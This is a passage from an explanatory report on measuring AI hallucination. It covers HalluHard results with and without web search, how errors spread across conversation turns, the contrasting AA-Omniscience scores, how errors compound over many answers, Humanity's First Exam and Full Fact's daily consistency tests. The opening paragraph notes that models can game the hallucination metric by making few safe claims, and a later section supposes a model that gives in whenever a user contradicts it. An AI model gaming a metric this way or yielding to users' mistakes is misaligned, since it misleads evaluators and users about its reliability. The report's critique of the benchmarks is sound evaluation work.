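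Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps the comparison fair between models that write long answers and models that write short ones. Sampling does stop the longest answers from dominating the result, but a model could still lower its hallucination rate by making only a few safe claims, as some did when developers trained them on similar scores.

### Does web search help?

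The HalluHard paper's own figures show that web search greatly reduced hallucination in both models tested with and without it, although accounts of the paper conflict on this. The table gives hallucination rates in percent. For those two models, the first figure is without search and the second is with it. The other two models were tested only without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GLM-4.7-thinking |
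| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 46.0 | 67.7 |
| Research | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| Medicine | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 31.7 | 59.2 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 | 61.9 | 77.1 |

The hallucination rate rose with search in two cases, GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance. Someone who looked only at those two results, or only at the 30% that remained, could wrongly conclude that search doesn't work.

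GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated less than Opus 4.5 without web search but more with it, so a company whose product searches the web should compare models with search switched on.

On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking with search gave few wrong references but still made many unsupported claims. Search reduced the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28% to 6%, and the share that the cited source didn't support from 74% to 52%. So with search, at least 46% of claims correctly referenced a real source that didn't support them.

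Fan and colleagues suggest that part of the trouble is that the models couldn't open the PDFs they found links to. They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Some of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, which would suit a student better than a researcher.

Letting a model reason can matter more than letting it search. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46% with no reasoning to 29% with a little. More reasoning did not steadily lower the rate, which was 34% at medium effort and 26% at high. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's rate.

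Reports from mid-2026 put GPT-5.4-Thinking at 46.8% and GLM-5.2 at 74.8%, both without search. OpenAI's reasoning models had thus dropped from 65% to 54% to 47% over three versions. The first drop can't be due to HalluHard, because GPT-5.2 came out two months before the paper. This shows that scores on a test can improve a good deal before any developer has seen it, but not that they can improve without evals, since OpenAI had its own factuality evals by then.

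### How an early error spreads

A chatbot receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own earlier answers. Suppose someone asks how doctors treat a rare condition, and the chatbot cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The person then asks what dose the guideline recommends. If the chatbot treats its first answer as fact, it has to invent a dose, and the person may then ask about side effects at that dose.

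In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in the later turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they counted how often models repeated a wrong reference from their first answer. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 wrong references (20%), GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152 (13%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

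Those counts only partly support the explanation. Between 80% and 96% of the wrong references never came back, so plain repetition can't account for most of the errors in later answers. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for more detail, and models hallucinate most on details. One way to separate the two causes would be to correct the first answer by hand and then ask the same follow-up. If the second answer improved, the early error was the cause.

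In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn. Conversations started with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for the model to make things up. So a longer conversation doesn't always produce more errors, and a developer needs to know what its own users tend to ask next.

If early errors do spread, catching one can also prevent later ones, a benefit that a single-question test doesn't measure. The appliance maker's chatbot could check the part numbers in each answer before adding it to the conversation, so that any wrong number it catches can't affect later answers.

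### A low rate and a high rate for the same model

GLM-5.2 did badly on HalluHard but has one of the lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, an online discussion, quotes rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5. The headline is misleading because these rates are calculated over the questions each model failed to get right, not all the answers it gave.

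Both results for GLM-5.2 can be true. Suppose a model knows 30 out of 100 facts. Someone asks it about each fact separately and tells it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. It gets 30 right, declines 50 and gets 20 wrong, so AA-Omniscience would give it a hallucination rate of 20/70, or 29%. Someone then asks the same model for long, cited answers that draw on all 100 facts. If it declines nothing and is wrong about all 70 facts it doesn't know, its hallucination rate on HalluHard is 70%.

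Part of that difference is arithmetic, because if the model left out the same 50 facts in its long answers, 20 of its 50 claims would be wrong, a rate of 40%. The rate rises from 40% to 70% because the model no longer declines. Fan and colleagues found the same change in a side experiment, where models abstained far more often on short questions than in long answers. The instruction to cite sources may also add errors, since Naboulsi found that asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in post-trained models.

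Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.2, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by more than 60 points, from about 90% to 28%. On HalluHard it fell only from 77.1% to 74.8%. Z.ai seems to have taught its models to decline short questions, and almost none of that carried over to long answers. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a buyer who chose GLM-5.2 to write cited reports because of its 28% rate on AA-Omniscience would have made a bad choice.

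The kind of question used to test abstention also matters. In their side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. A plausible reason is that a model has been exposed to traces of an obscure painting, enough to prompt a guess. The appliance maker would learn more by asking its chatbot about a rare oven than about one that never existed.

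### A hundred correct answers in a row

Even a very low error rate adds up over many answers. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Correct per answer | 10 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

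A company that wants a 95% chance of 100 correct answers in a row needs a model that is right about 99.95% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot 100 questions each, and 1,000 of the 100,000 answers are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 630 people get at least one. If they all concern rare medicines, and only 50 people ask about those, 950 people get none and the other 50 get an average of 20 each. The accuracy is 99% in both cases. The effect is similar when one error leads to others in the same conversation. For the same accuracy, fewer conversations contain errors, but those that do contain more of them.

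### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, to measure the gap between "usually right" and "always right". Google DeepMind released the test on 24 November. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

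The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues compare two scores. The lenient one gives a model credit for a family if it gets at least one of four attempts right. The strict one requires it to be right every time, across repeated runs and variations.

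The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers right only 89% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). With only 136 families, a difference of a few points between leading models could be chance. The weakest model in the paper's main comparison scored 18.6%, although it got at least one answer right in nearly every family.

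Rojas writes that the best model still gets about one in 13 easy questions wrong. The 7.6% behind this figure is the share of question families with at least one wrong answer. The error rate per answer is a good deal lower.

The questions are also unusual for easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would seem absurd to a person. This favors questions that 2026 models get wrong, so 92.4% probably understates Astra's reliability on everyday easy questions. It may also disadvantage the five models used to select the questions, as OpenAI's flagged conversations can disadvantage the models whose errors users flagged.

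Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Miscounting the mugs in a picture is a hallucination in the sense that the picture doesn't support the answer, but it has little to do with whether a model will invent a court case. The exam is therefore better evidence about consistency than about invented facts.

When a model has a perfect lenient score, one possible remedy is to ask a question several times and keep the most common answer, or abstain when the answers differ, as in the SimpleQA experiment. This would catch errors that the model makes only some of the time. It wouldn't help with a variation that the model gets wrong every time, and a model can fail one variation in every family and still have a perfect lenient score.

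### Answers that change from day to day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tests chatbots' consistency on questions that matter to the public. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five marking criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

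Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Full Fact also found that chatbots presented outdated information as current and gave one rule for the whole of the UK where the four nations have different ones. The second error matters for subjects such as prescription charges, which patients pay in England but not in Scotland.

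Asking a chatbot the same question every day reveals errors that a single test would probably miss. If the chatbot gets a question wrong on a random 10% of days, one test has a 10% chance of catching the error, a week of daily tests has a 52% chance, and ten weeks of daily tests are almost certain to catch it. But 70 answers to one question don't show how the chatbot would answer other questions, so repeating 22 questions can't replace testing a larger set.

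A chatbot's answer to a repeated question can change because it may find different web pages on different days, its developer may update the model, and the model usually picks its words partly at random. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness but doesn't make the model more accurate. Fan and colleagues ran GLM-4.7 on HalluHard at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, and its average hallucination rate stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%.

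Consistency is therefore worth little as a goal by itself. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate every day is consistent but wrong, and it should change its answer when the rate changes. For this reason, Full Fact also compares the chatbots' answers with its own benchmark answers. Publishing a correction may not be enough to fix an error. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them.

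### What people do that these tests don't

HalluHard's simulated user asks sensible follow-up questions and never insists that a correct answer is wrong. Real users misremember things, argue, change the subject and paste in documents. A model that gave in whenever someone contradicted it could do well on HalluHard and still confirm a user's mistake.

The conversations were also short, with only three answers each. If the rise in law and medicine continued, the tenth answer would be much worse than the third, but three points are too few to infer that. Fan and colleagues chose older papers and guidelines so that the models' training data could have included them. This avoids penalising a model for being out of date, the weakness Full Fact found.

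Fan and colleagues didn't test Gemini with search because their grader couldn't open the links it returned. They didn't test open models with search either, because the services they used didn't offer it. We therefore can't infer much from GLM-5.2's 74.8% about a product that gives the model a search tool. Humanity's First Exam has no tools and no follow-up questions. OpenAI's tests on production prompts come closer to the mix of things people ask, but the published rates don't show how often the same request gets a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

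A developer could test conversations and repetition together by running each conversation several times. The appliance maker might take 40 real conversations, run each one five times, and count how many stay free of invented facts in all five. But the customers wrote their later messages in reply to the old chatbot's answers. If the new chatbot asks which oven the customer owns instead of guessing, the recorded reply may make no sense. A simulated customer avoids this problem but will be more patient and better informed than many real ones, so the company would benefit from using both recorded conversations and simulated customers.
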